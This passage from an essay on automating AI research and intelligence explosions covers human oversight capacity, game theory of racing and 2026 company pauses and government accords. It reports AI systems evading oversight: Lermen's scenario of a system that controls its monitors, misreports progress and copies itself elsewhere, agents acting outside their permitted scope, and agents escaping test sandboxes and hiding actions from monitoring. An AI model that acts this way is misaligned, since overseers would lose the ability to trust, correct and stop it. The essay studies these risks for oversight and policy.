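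| New York's law takes effect after enactment | About a year | About 10 years |

Governments could protect some of this time by regulating generation time, the time between one model and the next. Ord showed that growth can reach infinity only if generation time rapidly approaches zero. A rule that every new model must spend at least three months in testing would prevent that. However, each model could still be an enormous improvement on the last, so the rule would also have to limit the size of the jumps. Chan and colleagues suggest considering limits on how much capabilities can increase within a given period. A regulator would have to choose a measure of capability, and companies would have a reason to argue for one that made their jumps look small. The rule would also have to cover improvements that don't need a new model, such as better scaffolding.

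### How much could people supervise?

Extra time helps only if people know what is going on. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates how much text automated researchers would produce. He counts in tokens, the fragments a model writes, and treats each as roughly one word.

- Ten thousand agents, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, write about a trillion tokens a day.
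- A thousand people, each reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, read about 100 million words a day.

The agents write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read. To keep up, people would need summaries that reduced a 100,000-word book to ten words. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months. If the number of agents grew at the same rate, the ratio would reach about a million after four years, and the summaries would have to reduce ten such books to one word.

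Lermen's figure of 1,000 tokens a second comes from a demonstration of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and agents may well be slower in practice. But even at a tenth of that speed, they would write a thousand times as much as people could read. A better objection is that people can check a sample. Nobody supervises a large organisation by reading everything its staff write. If 1% of transcripts contain a serious fault, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty transcript, however many transcripts there are. Sampling works much less well for rare faults. If only one transcript in a million is bad, the same chance requires a sample of about three million, and a machine that was secretly sabotaging research would probably do so rarely.

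Companies therefore use AI to choose what people look at. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. AI filters and summarises these, and people read about 50. From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people read between one in a million and one in two million of the transcripts on the company's most-used internal platform. Reading 50 selected transcripts is far more useful than reading 50 random ones, but only if the AI selects them well. An emergency could also overwhelm the readers. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, reading them all would take almost two years. People could presumably work faster in a crisis, but nobody knows whether they could work fast enough.

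Many monitors also depend on a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. Lermen points out that models don't always reason in these notes, and that some researchers are developing models that reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. An AI asked to make its successor more efficient might adopt such a method. People would then lose one of their best sources of information about how the AI reasons, even if no AI had tried to hide anything.

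People may also stop checking carefully. Researchers studying other kinds of automation have found that operators relax after a system has been right a few times, and Lermen expects the effect to be stronger in AI research because the work is harder to check. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing this by planting faults, such as a hidden weakness in a piece of code, and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published test like this for human reviewers at AI companies.

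In the worst case Lermen describes, a misaligned system takes control of the monitoring and makes capability progress look slower than it is and alignment progress look faster, so the researchers see no reason to stop. The system then rents computers elsewhere and copies itself onto them, so switching off one data centre no longer stops it. Models have already copied themselves to new servers in controlled tests. But the scenario also requires the system to break into other companies' data centres without anyone noticing, which would take much greater ability.

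### Losing control to machines that obey

People could also keep the authority to stop the process but lose the ability to use that authority well. Suppose a company's directors have to approve every large training run. One AI writes the proposal, another assesses the risks and a third summarises the objections. If the directors have no other source of information, their approval adds very little oversight, even if every AI has followed its instructions.

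According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at the leading companies still set the general direction of research in November 2026 and made the most important decisions about whether to go ahead. But waiting for people increasingly holds up the work. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, a session could be up to five times as fast, which gives companies a reason to remove the remaining human steps. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies publish a list of decisions they will never delegate. They also suggest testing the people who make those decisions with deliberately flawed proposals, to see how often they reject them.

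A whole society could also lose control more slowly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people's interests. Nobody has to plan this, because each step can make sense by itself. For example, a company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't. As people lose economic importance, they also have less political influence to protect what they have left.

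Owning the machines, being able to vote, and having honest AI advisers to warn them would give people real protection. But ownership of AI is very unequal, and both property and votes depend on a government that respects them. An AI that faithfully serves its owner may also be no help to anyone else. How much influence people would keep is hard to predict, but it would probably depend on the laws they passed while they still had plenty of influence.

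Control could also pass to a small group of people instead of to machines. A corrigible AI accepts correction from whoever is in charge of it, so corrigibility does not prevent this. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between governments, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think the others. A leader who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many officials and soldiers, some of whom may refuse. If AI did their work, the leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

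The spread of technology helps to limit such concentrations of power. Chan and colleagues cite research by Epoch AI finding that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best private ones. But if the leading company speeds up tenfold and the others don't, it will make as much progress in four months as it would in more than three years at today's pace.

### A game between two developers

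Even people who had enough time and understood the danger might carry on because they expected a rival to do so. Conitzer models this as a game in which two players, such as companies or countries, each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. Going ahead is worth 1 to the player who does it and causes expected damage r to both. If both go ahead and the damage adds up, each gets 1 − 2r. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

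| Damage | Both go ahead | You go ahead alone | Only your rival goes ahead | Neither goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1/4, adds up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| r = 3/4, adds up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| r = 3/2, adds up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| r = 3/2, doesn't add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When r is 1/4 or 3/4, you do better by going ahead whatever your rival does. If you both go ahead when r is 1/4, you both end up better off than if neither did. If you both go ahead when r is 3/4, you each end up at −1/2 when you could have had 0 by both holding back, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. When r is 3/2, going ahead hurts you more than it helps you, so neither of you should do it, even if the other does.

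These results hold because, when damage adds up, going ahead changes your own payoff by 1 − r, whatever your rival does. You therefore go ahead if r is below 1, but you would both prefer that nobody did if r is above 1/2. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1.

Now suppose a second project would add no damage, perhaps because one is enough to destroy everything. With r at 3/2, you should hold back if your rival does. But if your rival goes ahead, the damage is done anyway, and you may as well get the benefit. The game has two equilibria, outcomes in which neither player can do better by changing course alone. In one both hold back, and in the other both go ahead. This is a Stag Hunt, the situation Salib hoped AIs would be in.

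Conitzer compares AI companies to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and a single one could burn the whole house down. If one neighbour is going to light a candle anyway, the other loses nothing by lighting one too. It would be strange for two sensible people to end up this way, but they might if they had always lit tiny, harmless candles and the shop then started selling only very large ones. Conitzer thinks AI companies may similarly expect one another to press ahead because that was normal when the risks were smaller.

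A Stag Hunt is easier to escape than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player wants to hold back if the other will. If q is the probability that your rival holds back, holding back yourself is worth −r(1 − q) on average, and going ahead is worth 1 − r. Holding back is better when

q > 1 ÷ r

A developer has to be more than 67% sure that its rival will stop if r is 3/2, but only 10% sure if r is 10. Two developers who agreed that the danger was very great would therefore need little trust in each other to stop, and inspections could provide some of it.

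### Which game are AI companies playing?

Whether damage adds up depends on the kind of damage. Two companies whose agents break into other people's computers do about twice as much harm as one, but human extinction can happen only once. If two companies each had an independent 10% chance of causing it, the total risk would be 19%, nearly the sum of the two. But if both relied on the same alignment method and it was unsound, the second project would add almost nothing to the risk. AI companies use similar methods and copy one another's ideas, which makes a Stag Hunt more likely for the worst outcomes. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between his two models. If r is 3/2, the game remains a Stag Hunt as long as the second project adds less than two thirds as much damage as the first.

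Conitzer assumes that a rival's project affects you only through the damage r, and says that changing this wouldn't affect his argument. That is true if any other effect on you is the same whatever you do. But companies and governments mostly fear falling behind, a loss they can avoid by going ahead too. If being left behind adds more than 1/2 to your losses, you would have a reason to race a rival who had started, even in the third row of the table, where the project is bad for everyone, including its owner, and going ahead would otherwise make no sense.

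Giving both players the same r is also unrealistic. A chief executive who thinks r is 1/4 will go ahead, and a more worried rival may then follow. The danger grows with the number of developers. If each of ten has an independent 10% chance of deciding the risk is worth taking, the chance that at least one does is about 65%.

Companies automate research gradually, so a developer could pass the point where it should have stopped without deciding to. Conitzer suggests that people could make the choice clear-cut by agreeing on a red line. Rivals would also need a way to tell whether a company had crossed it, which is difficult when the most capable models are used only inside the company.

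### What companies did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at several companies acted outside their permitted scope, and companies responded by stopping some training and testing. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

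OpenAI paused again in September, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, got out of their isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a separate review, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

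These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop for a while, even in the middle of a race, and use the time well. But they were short, and each company decided for itself when to start again. They were also easy in one important way, because people were still doing enough of the work to know what they were pausing. OpenAI used its September pause to make its systems harder for models to escape from, which doesn't reduce the models' tendency to try.

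Some AI company leaders want to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea of a slowdown. A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* added to these calls. A week before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

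In a Stag Hunt, Amodei's first step could make the other two easier, because evaluators inside a company can tell its rivals whether it is keeping a promise to hold back. But agreeing with an essay commits a company to nothing, and evaluators can reassure rivals only if the company lets them publish what they find. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest that publishing will be hard, because the most informative evidence may also be useful to competitors.

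### What governments have agreed

President Trump rejected the idea that AI could take over the world and said the United States couldn't allow China to take the lead. His administration has instead relied on a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies agreed in September to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, including systems far below the superintelligence discussed here. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding.

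Officials and companies met on 3 December to set deadlines for safety measures. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee to review compliance. They also promised to announce how they will monitor their models' alignment in critical areas, to keep the models from getting into other systems unexpectedly. These measures could help people notice a problem sooner, but none of them limits how fast a company may improve its models.

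The United States and China also began to talk about AI. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two countries would hold an exchange by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as agreeing to discuss risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

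Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI shouldn't take major military actions autonomously. Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. An incident channel could prevent an accident from turning into a war, and regular talks might make later agreements easier. But neither country has promised to limit recursive self-improvement, and such a promise would be hard to check under the arrangements they have made so far.

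According to Pistillo and colleagues, two bills before the US Congress would give officials emergency powers over AI. The FRONTIER Act would give them to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Either official would still have to learn of an emergency in time to act. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report how long their staff take to review and fix problems, since a sudden increase in that time could be a warning.

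### Preparing before it starts

Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare before an intelligence explosion begins, because progress during one would be faster than normal policymaking. They set three priorities.

The first proposal is to find out what is happening inside AI companies. Governments could require standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving and what is holding progress back. To estimate the returns to research, they would also need to know how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and computing power to run AI researchers. Outside evaluators could test models before companies use them internally, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants.

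Chan and colleagues also want governments to develop ways of steering and limiting an explosion. For example, a company might have to show that it can monitor its automated research before expanding it. Some research might have to take place on computers with no internet connection. Governments and data centre operators could prepare to pause particular AI research workloads, which would be less disruptive than switching off whole buildings. Countries could also rehearse an explosion in war games, and develop ways to check one another's compliance with an agreement before they reach one.

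The remaining priority is helping society adapt. Governments could write emergency plans for a sudden loss of jobs or a loss of control over AI, and learn to use AI safely to speed up their decisions. They could protect checks on power by making sure that government AI systems follow the law and that citizens have AI good enough to help them detect abuses. Vaccines and other medical defences would need early support, because factories and clinics can't speed up as much as software.

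Most of these are proposals for policymakers to consider, not detailed rules. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several universities wrote the paper, and they may have been able to agree only at that level. More detailed proposals exist. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes 23 from the think tank IFP, which it calls "low-regret" because they should be worth doing even if no explosion comes. Measuring automation and preparing to pause are similar. They would be a small burden compared with an actual halt, and they would make a halt possible if people later decided they needed one.

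### The case against slowing down

If superintelligence could cure diseases, delaying it would mean that some people die who would have been cured. About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence could prevent a tenth of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to six million deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Counting future generations would make this small threshold even smaller, but the delay would still have to reduce the risk to save anyone.

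A government able to stop AI research could also misuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that poorly designed rules could let it slow every company except one it favours. Supporters of a halt therefore also have to worry about concentrated power, which is a good reason to divide the authority to stop research between several bodies and let courts review their decisions.

Trump's argument about China is strongest against stopping alone. In the Stag Hunt, the worst result for a player is to hold back while the rival goes ahead. The same payoffs give both countries a reason to seek an agreement, because both would be better off if neither went ahead. If the United States has a lead, it could also use some of it to work on safety and still stay in front. How much it could use depends on the size of the lead and on whether American companies would slow down for one another.

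Slowing down may also be unnecessary. Chan and colleagues accept that AI might become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give people more time. Slow experiments and supply chains might hold back AI's effects on the physical world. AI might also speed up safety research, and a halt that kept researchers from using the newest models could delay the discoveries it was meant to allow time for. Companies might keep buying chips during a pause in training, so progress might jump when training resumed.

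These objections are strongest against a long, general halt with no plan for ending it. They are much weaker against a pause with a definite purpose, such as repairing a monitoring system or finishing a test, and they hardly apply to building the ability to pause. Someone who thinks r is 1/4 can still want that ability, because the estimate might be wrong.
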